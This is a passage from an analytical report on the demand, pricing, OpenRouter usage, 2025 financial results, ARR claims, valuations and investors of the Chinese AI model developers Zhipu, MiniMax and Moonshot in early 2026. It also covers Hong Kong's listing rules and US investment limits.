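Zhipu gave the most detailed figures, in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. Its Coding Plan had more than 242,000 paying developers. Zhipu had raised the plan's price by 30% in February and ended discounts for first-time buyers, so the increase was even larger for new customers. API prices were 83% higher than at the end of 2025. Even so, Zhipu reported that demand had exceeded its computing capacity since February. These figures come from management's commentary, which is weaker evidence than the audited accounts in the same document.

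In March Zhipu launched the Claw Plan, a subscription for agents. It attracted more than 100,000 subscribers in two days and 400,000 in twenty. Sign-ups slowed from about 50,000 a day in the first two days to about 17,000 a day after that. Twenty days is too short to show whether people on monthly plans would renew. The subscriber count also includes both frequent users and people who signed up out of curiosity, and Zhipu had far more to gain from the frequent users.

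The evidence for Moonshot is thinner. An unnamed source told Bloomberg in March that the company's monthly sales after the launch of Kimi Claw exceeded its revenue for all of 2025. A Moonshot source also told Caixin Global that OpenClaw had brought a sharp increase in subscribers. Both may well be right that demand rose, but the comparison with 2025 is hard to interpret. If monthly sales were near the $8.3 million implied by Moonshot's reported ARR, revenue for all of 2025 must have been less than that. Monthly sales could also have been unusually high because many customers paid for a full year in advance.

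### What OpenRouter measured

OpenRouter offers some evidence from outside the companies. It gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account and publishes the number of tokens each model processes. In late February, the three companies' models held the top three places in OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026). M2.5 processed 2.83 trillion tokens in a week, Kimi K2.5 1.1 trillion and GLM-5 950 billion. Google's highest-placed model came fourth, with 838 billion. OpenClaw used the most tokens of the apps that let OpenRouter publish their usage, about twice as many as the coding agent Kilo Code, which came second.

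From February 1 to 26, MiniMax's M2.5 processed 4.55 trillion tokens and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 processed 4.02 trillion, according to KrASIA's *MiniMax, Moonshot lead AI usage*. M2.5 had been available for only about two weeks by then.

Some reports overstated what the rankings cover. Gülen (2026), in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, presented 61% as the Chinese share of all tokens on the site. The figure probably left out every model below tenth place, because the four Chinese models in the late-February top ten processed 61% of those ten models' tokens. HSBC's finding that Chinese models overtook American ones in early February, which Gordon cites, also covered only the top nine models.

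OpenRouter's figures also leave out most of the companies' business. They exclude customers who buy directly from Moonshot, MiniMax or Zhipu, people who use the companies' own apps, and the installations on customers' own computers that brought in most of Zhipu's revenue. They also exclude direct sales by American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so a lead on OpenRouter does not show a lead in the whole market.

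High usage can also bring in very little money. Pony Alpha topped the popularity rankings while it was free, and OpenClaw users could run Kimi K2.5 without paying. Other companies can also host open-weight models, and OpenRouter counts those tokens even if the developer earns nothing from them. Even if MiniMax had earned the full list price on all 2.83 trillion M2.5 tokens that week, with the same mix of input and output as in the worked example, it would have made between $0.5 million and $0.9 million, or roughly $25–50 million over a year at that rate. That would have been a large addition to its 2025 revenue of $79 million, but its market value was about $38 billion.

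Chinese models led usage on OpenRouter in February but must have lost that lead by late April. Yicai's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the week ending 22 November was their thirtieth in a row in the lead, which means the streak began in the week ending 3 May. Total usage on the site had reached 210 trillion tokens a week by November. Investors who expected token use to keep growing were right, but by then DeepSeek's models held the top two places.

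### Did the price rises prove pricing power?

Zhipu's management took the higher prices as proof that the company with the most capable model can set its own price. An AI professional quoted by Shanghai Securities News, in the Wallstreetcn article on the February jump, saw them as a sign that Chinese models had become more competitive. But a price rise during a shortage is weak evidence of pricing power, because even companies with worse models can charge more when supply is short.

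Zhipu's account suggests that it had more demand than it could serve, and raising prices is a normal way to ration limited computing power. Its costs had probably changed too. GLM-5 uses about 40 billion parameters for each token, compared with 32 billion in the previous model, which would add about a quarter to the basic computing needed per token. The technique borrowed from DeepSeek offset some of that on long texts. Zhipu had also been selling access to its models for little more than they cost to run, with a gross margin of 18.9% in its cloud business in 2025.

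There is some evidence on the other side. Many customers still wanted Zhipu's models even though MiniMax and Moonshot offered cheaper ones. An industry-wide chip shortage should also have pushed MiniMax towards higher prices, yet it launched M2.5 as a low-cost model. But M2.5 uses only a quarter as many parameters per token as GLM-5, so the same chips can process far more of its tokens, and the shortage may have affected MiniMax less.

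Even if customers do prefer GLM-5, Zhipu cannot easily keep its price far above the cost of computing, because it gave away the model's weights. Any company with enough chips can offer GLM-5 and undercut Zhipu. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent integrated the model into their services within 24 hours of its release, according to the Knowledge Atlas Technology announcement. Zhipu's position is therefore strongest while chips are scarce.

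Profit margins are a better test than prices. If Zhipu's cost per token had stayed the same, an 83% price rise across its cloud business would have lifted the gross margin from 19% to about 56%. A much smaller increase would mean that higher computing costs or discounts had offset most of the price rise. Even a margin near 56% would not be conclusive if chips remained scarce, because shortages can also produce high profits. To pass the test, Zhipu would have to keep its prices up after it and its competitors had enough computing power to serve everyone.

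## How much were the companies earning, and how much growth did the prices assume?

Zhipu and MiniMax had combined revenue of about $184 million in 2025. On 26 March 2026, their shares were worth about $80 billion in total, more than 400 times that revenue. To earn a reasonable return, a buyer at that price needed sales to at least double every year for about five years. Moonshot publishes no accounts, but press reports suggest that it earned much less than either rival in 2025.

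### The 2025 accounts

MiniMax published its results on 2 March and Zhipu on 31 March. The table converts Zhipu's figures at 6.9 yuan to the dollar.

| 2025 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 724.3 million yuan ($105 million) | $79.0 million |
| Growth on 2024 | 132% | 159% |
| Gross margin, 2024 | 56.3% | 12.2% |
| Gross margin, 2025 | 41.0% | 25.4% |
| Research and development | 3.18 billion yuan ($461 million) | $252.8 million |
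| Adjusted loss | 3.18 billion yuan ($461 million) | $250.9 million |
| Reported loss | 4.72 billion yuan ($684 million) | $1.87 billion |
| Cash, deposits and financial investments at year-end | about 2.7 billion yuan ($398 million) | $1.05 billion |

Zhipu still earned 74% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers. Its cloud sales, which include the API and the Coding Plan, almost quadrupled to 190 million yuan (about $28 million), close to the $26 million that MiniMax earned from its API and other services for businesses. Investors in February were excited about agents, which mostly use models through an API, but this business was small at both companies.

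Zhipu's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, fell by 15 percentage points. The Knowledge Atlas Technology announcement attributes this to the growing share of cloud sales, which had a margin of only 18.9%, and to a "temporary decline" in the margin on installations, from 66.0% to 48.8%. The decline on installations accounted for most of the fall. If that margin had stayed at 66%, the company's overall margin would have been about 54%.

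It may not be temporary, either. Dolphin Research's *Zhipu* (2026) says installations take a lot of labour, so costs rise along with sales. In the second half of 2025, installation revenue grew 57% from a year earlier, but gross profit on installations grew only 5%. Cloud revenue rose about 430% over the same period, but total revenue growth slowed to 99% because cloud revenue was still much smaller than installation revenue.

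MiniMax grew faster and became more efficient. Its annual report shows that consumer apps brought in $53.1 million, two-thirds of revenue, and that customers outside mainland China supplied 73% of revenue. The company cut its selling costs by 40% while its sales more than doubled, so its growth no longer depended on advertising spending. Revenue beat the analysts' average forecast of $71.4 million, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026).

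Zhipu spent 4.4 yuan on research and development for every yuan of revenue, and MiniMax spent $3.20 for every dollar. Most of this spending goes toward building the next model, and a model stays competitive for only about a year. Dolphin Research therefore compares each year's revenue with the previous year's research spending. Zhipu's 2025 revenue covered 33% of its 2024 research spending, and MiniMax's covered 42%.

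Even these percentages overstate how much research the companies could fund from sales, because revenue also has to pay for the computers that serve customers. Gross profit covered only 14% of the previous year's research spending at Zhipu and 11% at MiniMax.

Zhipu's gross profit of 297 million yuan did not cover its selling and administrative costs of 896 million, although Wallstreetcn's *Wall Street on KNOWLEDGE ATLAS Earnings* (2026) claimed that it did and that the whole loss was therefore an investment in new models. Gross profit for the full year was too low even with share-based pay left out of those costs. Dolphin Research's notes of the results call, *Zhipu (Trans)* (2026), contain a weaker version of the claim that leaves it out. Subtracting all 558 million yuan of Zhipu's share-based pay would still leave 338 million in costs. Some of that pay must have gone to researchers, whose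 costs are in a different line, so the remaining costs would be even higher.

### Why MiniMax reported a loss of $1.87 billion

MiniMax's reported loss was 24 times its revenue. About 85% of the loss, or $1.59 billion, came from revaluing shares that the company had sold to private investors. The revaluation used no cash.

Before its listing, MiniMax raised money by selling convertible redeemable preferred shares. The owners could convert these into ordinary shares or, in some circumstances, redeem them by making the company buy them back. Because MiniMax might have had to pay cash for the shares, it recorded them as a liability, as it would a debt.

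The company then had to update the liability as the shares became more valuable. If an investor pays $100 for preferred shares and their value later rises to $300, the company records a liability of $300 instead of $100. It books the investor's $200 paper gain as a loss, even though its own bank balance hasn't changed.

The liability for MiniMax's preferred shares rose from $1.58 billion to $3.60 billion during 2025, according to the balance sheet published with its results (MiniMax, 2026). Revaluation accounts for nearly $1.6 billion of the increase. The other $0.4 billion or so was probably mostly new preferred shares, for which MiniMax did receive cash. The company's cash and financial investments rose from $881 million to $1.05 billion over the year.

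The preferred shares became ordinary shares when MiniMax listed on 9 January, and the liability disappeared. At the end of December, the company's liabilities had exceeded its assets by $2.65 billion. Without the preferred shares, its assets would have exceeded its liabilities by about $950 million, before counting the money from the listing. Companies don't revalue their own ordinary shares, so the loss should not recur.

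Zhipu's accounts had a similar item, but it was only 937 million yuan, or about $136 million. The two companies were worth nearly the same at their offer prices, so the difference probably comes from accounting methods. Zhipu's notes list only investments and convertible bonds as items carried at their current value, so its liability to investors was more likely based on the price at which it would have had to buy back their shares. That price does not change with the company's valuation.

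The adjusted losses are much better for comparing the two companies because they leave out these charges. But they also leave out share-based pay, which is a real cost to shareholders because it gives part of the company to employees. Zhipu's share-based pay rose from 24 million yuan in 2024 to 558 million in 2025. Including it would raise the adjusted loss for 2025 from 3.18 billion yuan to 3.74 billion.

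### What did Moonshot earn?

Moonshot's reported figures come from people with an interest in the company or from unnamed sources. TechNode's *Kimi's Moonshot AI sees revenue surge, secures over $700 million* (2026) cited sources who said in late February that Kimi K2.5 had brought in more revenue in 20 days than Moonshot earned in all of 2025, and that foreign sales had overtaken domestic ones.

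Wang Xinyu, a partner at Meituan's venture arm, is quoted in TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026) as saying that Moonshot's ARR was more than $100 million in early March, a figure Jiemian had attributed to unnamed people. He added that ARR passed $200 million in April. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) also gives the $200 million figure and attributes it to Moonshot's financial adviser. Neither source is independent, because Wang's firm led the May funding round and the adviser worked for Moonshot. Both may have been repeating the company's own count.

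If both the 20-day claim and the $100 million are accurate, Moonshot's revenue for the whole of 2025 was probably below $5.5 million, and a valuation of $18 billion would be more than 3,000 times that amount. An ARR of $100 million is about $5.5 million every 20 days, and sales in February were presumably somewhat lower than in early March. Actual revenue in 2025 may well have been higher, because yearly subscriptions paid in advance could have inflated sales in those 20 days.

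Moonshot could probably have sold more than it did. Jiemian reported, according to CnTechPost, that the company ran short of capacity soon after K2.5 came out, and that some business customers offered spending commitments and prepaid guarantees worth tens of millions of dollars to get priority. These sums are large next to an ARR of $100 million, which suggests that a few customers could account for much of Moonshot's growth.

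### What the ARR figures measured

Investors paid more attention to ARR than to the accounts. Zhipu's 2025 revenue was slightly below analysts' estimates, according to Invezz's *Zhipu shares jump 30% after debut earnings fuel China AI buzz* (2026), and its second-half margin was the lowest Dolphin Research had recorded. The shares still rose about 30% on 1 April, adding roughly $12 billion to the company's market value. Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan called the ARR figure the biggest surprise in the results.

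Dividing each company's ARR by twelve gives the approximate monthly sales behind it.

| Company | ARR | Month | Implied monthly sales | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over $150 million | February | $12.5 million | Management, on the results call |
| Zhipu | about 1.7 billion yuan ($250 million) | March | 142 million yuan ($21 million) | Management, with the results |
| Moonshot | over $100 million | early March | $8.3 million | Unnamed people, later an investor |

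MiniMax's figure is the easiest to check. Its February sales were nearly twice its 2025 monthly average of $6.6 million, according to KrASIA's *MiniMax's ARR tops USD 150 million* (2026), which reported the February figure from the call. MiniMax released M2.5 on 12 February, so the month includes only about two weeks of sales from that model.

Zhipu's sales grew much faster. At the March 2026 rate, one month of API sales equalled three-quarters of its cloud revenue for all of 2025. Management also said that API ARR had grown 60-fold in twelve months, but this was from a small base. It implies that the API was bringing in only about 2.4 million yuan a month in March 2025.

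The sources disagree about how much of this growth came in early 2026. Wallstreetcn puts API ARR at about 500 million yuan at the end of 2025, which implies 3.4-fold growth by the end of March, but the same article also gives the increase as 6.4-fold. Management said on the call that ARR had grown "nearly 10x" from March to December 2025 and 60-fold by the following March, which fits the higher figure.

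Zhipu's accounts fit a 3.4-fold increase better than a 6.4-fold one. Its cloud revenue in the second half of 2025 was about 160 million yuan, or 320 million at a yearly rate. Because sales were growing quickly, ARR at the end of December should be higher than that. A 3.4-fold increase would put it at 500 million yuan, but a 6.4-fold increase would put it at only about 270 million.

Part of the growth in Zhipu's ARR came from the 83% rise in API prices since December. If all customers had paid the full increase, a 3.4-fold rise in ARR would mean that they bought about 1.9 times as much. Subscription prices rose less, so the real increase in volume was probably somewhat larger.

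Zhipu's actual sales were still well below the rate its ARR implied. If its monthly API sales rose steadily from 42 million yuan in December to 142 million in March, they totaled about 300 million yuan in the first quarter, compared with 425 million for a quarter of its ARR. Zhipu would have to keep sales at March's level for the rest of the year to earn even 1.6 billion yuan from the API in 2026.

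ARR can overstate the coming year's revenue, because customers can leave and competitors can cut prices. Dolphin Research gives the example of Keling, a Chinese video-generation business, which had an ARR of more than $300 million in January 2026 but, because of competition, a full-year sales forecast no higher than that. For a company that keeps growing, ARR understates the coming year's revenue.

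The three figures also cover different things. Zhipu's March figure covers only the API and leaves out installations, which earned 534 million yuan in 2025. MiniMax's probably includes app subscriptions as well as API sales. It isn't clear what Moonshot's includes. ARR has no standard definition. Wallstreetcn cautioned in September that Zhipu's ARR forecast was based on management's view of annualised orders, and that its reported revenue could differ.

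### How much growth does a $40 billion price require?

A simple calculation shows how much revenue would justify a share price, given three assumptions: the yearly return investors want, how long they will wait, and what multiple of sales the company will be worth at the end.

Suppose investors buy a company for $40 billion and want a return of 15% a year for five years. After five years, the company must be worth 1.15⁵, or 2.01, times what they paid, which is about $80 billion. If the market then values it at 10 times its past year's revenue, that revenue must be about $8 billion.

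Zhipu's 2025 revenue of $105 million would have to multiply by 77 in five years, which means growing roughly 140% a year. If the starting point is instead the March ARR of $250 million, revenue would have to multiply by 32, or double every year.

The required growth therefore depends heavily on the starting point. The 2025 accounts are too low a base, since Zhipu was clearly selling far more by March 2026. The ARR is on the high side because it treats one very good month as normal, but it leaves out revenue from installations. Adding that revenue at its 2025 level would lower the required growth to about 90%.

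The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Revenue needed | Yearly growth from 2025 revenue | Yearly growth from March ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% return, 5 years, 10 times sales | $8.0 billion | 138% | 100% |
| 10% return instead of 15% | $6.4 billion | 128% | 92% |
| Final multiple of 20 | $4.0 billion | 107% | 74% |
| Final multiple of 5 | $16.1 billion | 174% | 130% |
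| 10 years instead of 5 | $16.2 billion | 65% | 52% |
| 25% more shares after 5 years | $10.1 billion | 149% | 109% |

The final price-to-sales multiple makes a big difference. Investors will pay 20 times sales only if they still expect fast growth or very high profits. If competition keeps profits low, even 5 times sales could be too much. At 10 times sales, a company that keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit costs 40 times its yearly profit, already a high price for a business of that size.

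Allowing more time lowers the yearly growth rate required, but it doubles the revenue that the company must eventually reach. Sales would still have to grow by more than 50% every year for a decade.

Selling new shares raises the value the company must reach, because existing shareholders then own a smaller part of it. If the number of shares grows by a quarter, the company must be worth $100 billion for the original buyers to get their 15% a year. Zhipu was likely to sell more shares, since its cash, deposits and short-term investments, together with the 4.5 billion yuan it raised in the listing, would cover about 2.3 years of adjusted losses at the 2025 rate.

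High share prices made raising money cheap, though. At a market value of $40 billion, Zhipu could cover another year's adjusted loss by selling new shares worth little more than 1% of the company. It would dilute shareholders by 25% if it spent much more, or if it had to raise money after the share price had fallen.

MiniMax had a slightly harder target. At a valuation of $40 billion, its revenue needed to grow about 150% a year from its 2025 level, or 120% a year from its February ARR. At a valuation of $18 billion, Moonshot needed revenue of $3.6 billion after five years, or growth of about 105% a year from its March ARR.

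### Why some analysts thought this possible

JPMorgan expected Zhipu to grow even faster than the $40 billion price required. According to Wallstreetcn, the bank forecast that revenue would rise from 724 million yuan in 2025 to 3.2 billion in 2026, 19.7 billion in 2028 and 98.8 billion (about $14 billion) in 2030. That is average growth of 167% a year. The bank expected Zhipu's first adjusted profit in 2029. Zhipu itself had given no date, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu posts 132 percent rise in annual revenue on AI boom*.

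JPMorgan based its price target of HK$950 a share on that forecast. It expected a profit of 20.4 billion yuan in 2030 and valued the company at 30 times that, or about 611 billion yuan. It then discounted this value by 15% a year to the end of 2026. Four years of discounting gives about 350 billion yuan, or roughly HK$900 a share, close to the target. The 2030 value is only about six times sales, so the target depends more on very fast growth than on a generous final multiple.

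Brokers were similarly hopeful about MiniMax. KrASIA lists JPMorgan, UBS, Goldman Sachs and three Chinese brokers that recommended the shares and set price targets above HK$1,000, compared with a closing price of HK$752.50 on 2 March. UBS and Goldman Sachs liked its range of models, JPMorgan liked that it earned money from both consumers and businesses, and several of the brokers pointed to its sales abroad. MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, predicted that better models could raise token use by ten to a hundred times.

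The best argument for such growth was that Anthropic had already grown faster. Dolphin Research noted that Anthropic's revenue rose from $100 million to $1 billion in one year, then to $10 billion in another. Its revenue thus grew a hundredfold in two years, while Zhipu needed 32-fold growth in five. Zhipu's management repeatedly compared the company to Anthropic on the results call, because both aimed to sell the most capable models for difficult work such as programming.

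Management also argued that only a shortage of computing power was holding sales back, estimating daily demand at one to two times what Zhipu could serve. This suggested that sales could grow over the next few months, but it was weak evidence about the next five years. Even if demand was twice Zhipu's capacity, meeting all of it at March prices would double sales only once, and the share price required five doublings.

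Management's estimate of what programmers can afford is a better guide to the size of the market. It estimated that American developers who subscribe to two or three top models spend about 5% of their salary on them. The same share of an average Chinese IT salary of about $33,000 would be $138 a month. At that price, Zhipu would need about 4.9 million subscribers to earn $8 billion a year from subscriptions alone, about twenty times the 242,000 on its Coding Plan in March 2026. Those subscribers were most likely paying far less than $138, since management said that Chinese prices were well below that, so Zhipu would also need a large price rise. Businesses that buy through the API could make up much of the shortfall in revenue.

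### Why others doubted it

Even the optimistic banks disagreed widely. Morgan Stanley also recommended Zhipu's shares, but its price target was only HK$560. The shares had cost roughly HK$700 before the results, so they were too expensive by the bank's own estimate. The target valued Zhipu at about 53 times expected sales for 2027, which implies revenue of around 4.1 billion yuan that year. JPMorgan expected 7.3 billion. When two banks differ this much over sales less than two years away, their forecasts for 2030 can't be very reliable.

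JPMorgan's target had also followed the share price up, from HK$400 before the February surge to HK$800 and then HK$950. News about demand had improved over those weeks, so the increases may have been justified. Still, a target that more than doubles in about two months is weak evidence that the market price was right.

Zhang Beibei made the sceptical case in Huxiu's *同为大模型，为何智谱万亿，Minimax却腰斩？* (2026), published in June, when Zhipu's shares cost about three times as much as in March. Zhang valued the company at around 500 times its ARR and estimated that sales would have to double every year for five or six years to bring that down to the multiples of OpenAI and Anthropic. Five or six years is too long on Zhang's own assumptions, because four doublings would reduce a multiple of 500 to 31 and a fifth would reduce it to 16. Zhang also divided a June share price by March's ARR, which overstates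 the multiple if sales had grown since.

But the calculation is lenient in a more important way, because it assumes that the share price stays flat while sales grow. The same method gives a multiple of 160 for March. If sales then doubled every year for four years, the multiple would fall to 10, but shareholders would have gained nothing over that time.

The companies' prices are also harder to justify together than one at a time. On the assumptions used above, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot would need combined revenue of almost $20 billion after five years. Frost & Sullivan had estimated the market for China's independent model developers at about $740 million in 2024. Foreign customers could supply much of the difference, and MiniMax and Moonshot already earned most of their money abroad. But the three were competing for many of the same programmers, and all faced competition from DeepSeek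 and China's largest technology companies.

Profit is the most doubtful part of the optimistic forecasts. JPMorgan expected Zhipu's gross margin to be 37% in 2028 and its profit in 2030 to be about 21% of revenue. If the gross margin was still 37% in 2030, Zhipu would have only 16% of its revenue, or about 16 billion yuan, for research, selling and administration, compared with the 4.1 billion yuan it spent on them in 2025. Its revenue would have to grow 136-fold while these costs grew only fourfold, and its research spending rose by 45% in 2025 alone. Dolphin Research thought breaking even was almost impossible while developers had to keep training new models at this pace. Zhipu could save money by training new models more slowly, but it would risk losing the customers who were paying more for its best model.

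## Who put in the money, and why into these companies?

Most of the known money behind Moonshot's rise to a $10 billion valuation came from existing investors, including Alibaba and Tencent. Zhipu and MiniMax sold their new shares to sovereign funds, insurers, fund managers and the Hong Kong public. Those buyers paid the January offer prices, and little is known about who bought shares in February at six times those prices.

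### Moonshot's existing backers

IDG Capital led Moonshot's December round. Existing shareholders, including Alibaba, Tencent and the venture firm 5Y Capital, jointly led the next large round, of more than $700 million, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot valuation set to quadruple to $18 billion* (2026).

Existing shareholders often know a company's latest sales, which outsiders can only guess at, so their willingness to pay more than twice December's price is some evidence of the company's value. A price set by outsiders would be better evidence, because existing shareholders also gain on paper when the price rises. A stake worth $215 million in December would have been worth about $465 million at the new share price.

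There is even less evidence about who invested at the $18 billion valuation. When Bloomberg reported the figure in March, it was unclear who was taking part in the round. The press named buyers, including Meituan's venture arm and the state-owned operator China Mobile, only in May, in CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot to raise $2 billion at $20 billion valuation* (2026).

### Who bought shares in the two listings

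More than half of MiniMax's offering went to 14 cornerstone investors. A cornerstone investor gets a guaranteed number of shares in a Hong Kong listing in return for promising not to sell them for a fixed period, usually six months. The 14 invested about $349 million and included Alibaba, South Korea's Mirae Asset and the Chinese fund manager E Fund, according to Pandaily's *MiniMax Launches IPO, Set to List on HKEX on January 9*. Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund invested $65 million, according to MEXC's *Adia backs IPO of Chinese AI startup MiniMax* (2025), which cites the company's exchange filing.

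Well-known foreign institutions bought many of the remaining MiniMax shares. PE Insights' *GIC and Baillie Gifford back MiniMax in $619m Hong Kong AI IPO*, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, lists Singapore's sovereign fund GIC, the Scottish fund manager Baillie Gifford, Norway's sovereign fund and Schroders as buyers. Sovereign funds and asset managers that do not bet on falling prices took most of the shares available to institutions. The public applied for over 1,830 times the shares set aside for it, according to Bloomberg's *MiniMax jumps 91% in Hong Kong debut after $619m IPO* (2026).

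Among MiniMax's earlier backers, the games company miHoYo owned 5.7% of the company in March and IDG owned 2.5%, according to MiniMax's *The Stock Exchange’s Approval of the Company as a Commercial Company* (2026). miHoYo is also an important customer of MiniMax.

Zhipu had 11 cornerstone investors, including the Chinese insurer Taikang Life, according to Caixin Global. It had also raised money from local governments during 2025. Global Neighbours' *China’s Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* lists 500 million yuan from a state company in Zhuhai, 300 million from Chengdu and 200 million from Beijing. Investors including two Hangzhou state firms supplied more than 1 billion yuan in March, and Shanghai funds added another 1 billion in July. The March total may include the money from Zhuhai and Chengdu, so the sum is between about 2.2 and 3 billion yuan. If it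 all went into Zhipu itself, it made up between a quarter and a little over a third of the 8.3 billion yuan that Zhipu reported raising before its listing.

The involvement of these investors is weak evidence that the later share prices were justified. Abu Dhabi's fund agreed to buy shares at a price that valued MiniMax at $6.5 billion. By 20 February, the shares it bought for $65 million were worth about $380 million, but it had promised not to sell until July. Even if the fund thought MiniMax was badly overpriced by then, it could not have sold.

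The later buyers were probably a mix. Steven Leung of the broker UOB Kay Hian told Bloomberg that both short-term speculators and long-term institutions were buying MiniMax on its first day of trading. In February, Vey-Sern Ling of the bank Union Bancaire Privée described retail investors' interest in Zhipu and MiniMax as strong, Bloomberg reported. Neither Leung nor Ling gave figures.

### What Alibaba gained besides a higher share price

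Alibaba invested in all three companies, although it has its own chatbot, Qwen. One likely reason is that model developers need a lot of computing power, which Alibaba sells. In *Tencent, Alibaba Place Bets on Startups Racing to Become China’s OpenAI*, Osawa and Liu had already linked the success of some start-ups, including Moonshot, to backing from companies with large cloud businesses.

MiniMax has published how much it buys from Alibaba. Because Alibaba owns more than a tenth of the company, Hong Kong's rules require MiniMax to disclose their dealings and set yearly limits on them. The table uses the figures in MiniMax's *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026).

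| Period | MiniMax's purchases from Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba's purchases of MiniMax's API services |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.1 million | $41,376 |
| 2024 | $10.0 million | $33,284 |
| 2025 | $75.9 million | $341,244 |
| First half of 2026 | $75.6 million | $501,704 |

In 2025, MiniMax earned $79.0 million from its customers and spent almost as much with Alibaba Cloud. The cloud bill equaled about 30% of its research and development spending. Some of the money that Alibaba and others invested in MiniMax therefore came back to Alibaba as revenue.

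That doesn't prove that Alibaba bought its stake to win the business. MiniMax describes Alibaba's prices as standard and comparable to other suppliers', so MiniMax might have bought the same services without the investment. Only part of Alibaba's cloud revenue is profit, because it also has to pay for chips and electricity.

By March, Alibaba's stake in MiniMax was worth far more than its cloud contract with the company. Alibaba owned 11.36% of MiniMax in August. A stake of that size would have been worth about $740 million at the offer price and $4.5 billion when MiniMax was valued at $40 billion. The increase is roughly 50 times what Alibaba Cloud earned from MiniMax in 2025.

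Access to models is a less convincing motive for investing. Companies don't need a stake in a developer to use its open-weight models, and ByteDance, which is not among Zhipu's known major backers, adopted GLM-5 as readily as Alibaba did. Alibaba has more to gain from MiniMax's speech and audio models, which it plans to use in its media services, but it could presumably buy those as an ordinary customer.

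A stake in a rival also works as insurance. If programmers prefer Kimi to Qwen, Alibaba loses customers but its Moonshot shares become more valuable. Alibaba had all of these motives before 2026, so they explain why it kept investing better than they explain why it accepted a much higher price in February.

### Hong Kong's listing boom

Zhipu and MiniMax went public at a very good time. *China went from uninvestable to unavoidable* (Gordon, 2026) reports that new listings in Hong Kong raised almost $14 billion in the first quarter of 2026, nearly 490% more than a year earlier. The increase is so large partly because listings raised only around $2.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025. But the recovery was well under way by the end of 2025. That year, 114 listings raised $36.5 billion, the most since 2021, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup MiniMax Group raises $619m in Hong Kong IPO*.

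The two companies together raised about $1.2 billion, less than a tenth of the quarter's total. About half of the 11 companies that planned to list in January were AI companies, and the chip designer Biren had just gained 76% on its first day. Leung suggested that some investors were also moving money out of the United States because they feared an AI bubble there.

Foreign investors had largely avoided Chinese technology shares after a regulatory crackdown earlier in the decade. Drew Bernstein of the accounting firm Marcum Asia told Gordon that China had gone "from uninvestable to unavoidable" in a short time.

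A strong market for new listings probably helped the companies sell their shares, but it does not explain the later rise in their prices. Companies that listed in Hong Kong in 2025 rose by an average of 40% on their first day. Zhipu rose only 13%, to HK$131.50, according to Cha, in *China’s AI firm Zhipu climbs in debut, lagging hardware peers*. A filing by Zhipu shows that the investment bank CICC, whose job was to support the price after the listing, bought 722,600 shares that day at or just below the offer price of HK$116. Investors were therefore willing to sell at HK$116 during the listing boom, yet six weeks later the price was HK$725.

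### Beijing's support and the Chapter 18C route

The Chinese government wanted the country to have its own leading AI companies, partly because the United States was restricting exports of advanced chips. The Star's *Alibaba, Abu Dhabi back AI startup MiniMax’s IPO* (2026) reports that government support encouraged companies to raise money and expand faster. Beijing's city government celebrated Zhipu's listing in *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026).

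Hong Kong's stock exchange had also made listing easier. Companies normally have to pass tests of profit, revenue or cash flow, which young technology firms with large losses often fail. Since 2023, Chapter 18C of the exchange's rules has let some of them list anyway. A company with yearly revenue below HK$250 million (about $32 million) can qualify as "pre-commercial", but its share name must include the letter P as a warning to investors.

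MiniMax listed with that warning because its 2024 revenue, about $30.5 million (HK$238 million), was just short of the threshold. Its 2025 revenue was more than twice the threshold, so the exchange approved its new status as a commercial company, and the P was removed on 18 March. The change probably had little effect on the price, because investors had known the 2025 revenue since 2 March.

Chapter 18C let investors buy shares in two model developers on the exchange in January, which they could not otherwise have done, but it did not determine what those shares were worth. State investment doesn't explain the timing of the rise, because local governments had made most of their known investment in Zhipu by July 2025. Caixin Global reported that Zhipu was then valued at more than 20 billion yuan ($2.9 billion). MiniMax relied much more on technology companies and foreign funds, yet by 20 February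 its shares had risen almost as much from their offer price as Zhipu's had.

### Whom did the American limits keep out?

The United States put Zhipu on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in January 2025, according to TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment from Shanghai State-Backed Firms*. The list restricts exports of American technology to the companies on it but does not stop people from buying their shares.

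Since January 2025, a separate American rule has banned some American investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum-computing companies and required investors to report others. Zhipu sold its new shares only to buyers who did not count as "US persons" under this rule. MiniMax's offering notice allowed sales to large American institutions but not to the American public.

The rule largely exempts shares that already trade on an exchange, so an American fund that could not buy Zhipu shares in the offering could buy them as soon as trading began. This may have added to demand after the listing, but the weak first day suggests that few American buyers were waiting.

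MiniMax's shares more than doubled on their first day of trading, while Zhipu's had gained 13% on theirs the day before. The difference in American investors' access to the two companies may be one reason, but MiniMax also earned most of its revenue abroad and had attracted many more foreign institutions.

The limits mattered more for Moonshot because its shares were not listed on an exchange. They made it harder for American venture firms to invest, so the company depended more on Chinese backers. All else being equal, fewer possible buyers should mean a lower valuation. The limits may partly explain why Moonshot was worth less than its listed rivals, but they cannot explain why its valuation rose.

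Political tension may also have helped Hong Kong. Gordon notes that New York has much more capital and that Chinese companies might prefer to list there if politics were not an obstacle.

### Were investors buying AI or Chinese technology in general?

The Hang Seng Tech Index barely moved in the week when Zhipu's share price more than doubled. If Hong Kong's revival, official support or money leaving the United States had driven the gains that week, other Chinese technology shares should have risen too, though the index is only a rough test of this.

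The test is limited because it covers only one week and because the index includes very large companies whose own problems could have offset a general rise. Shares in Chinese chip companies also jumped on 12 February, so some investors were buying AI more broadly. But general enthusiasm for AI would not explain why Zhipu gained three times as much as MiniMax. Zhipu's new model and its decision to raise its prices better explain that gap.

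### Scarcity and the move out of Alibaba and Tencent

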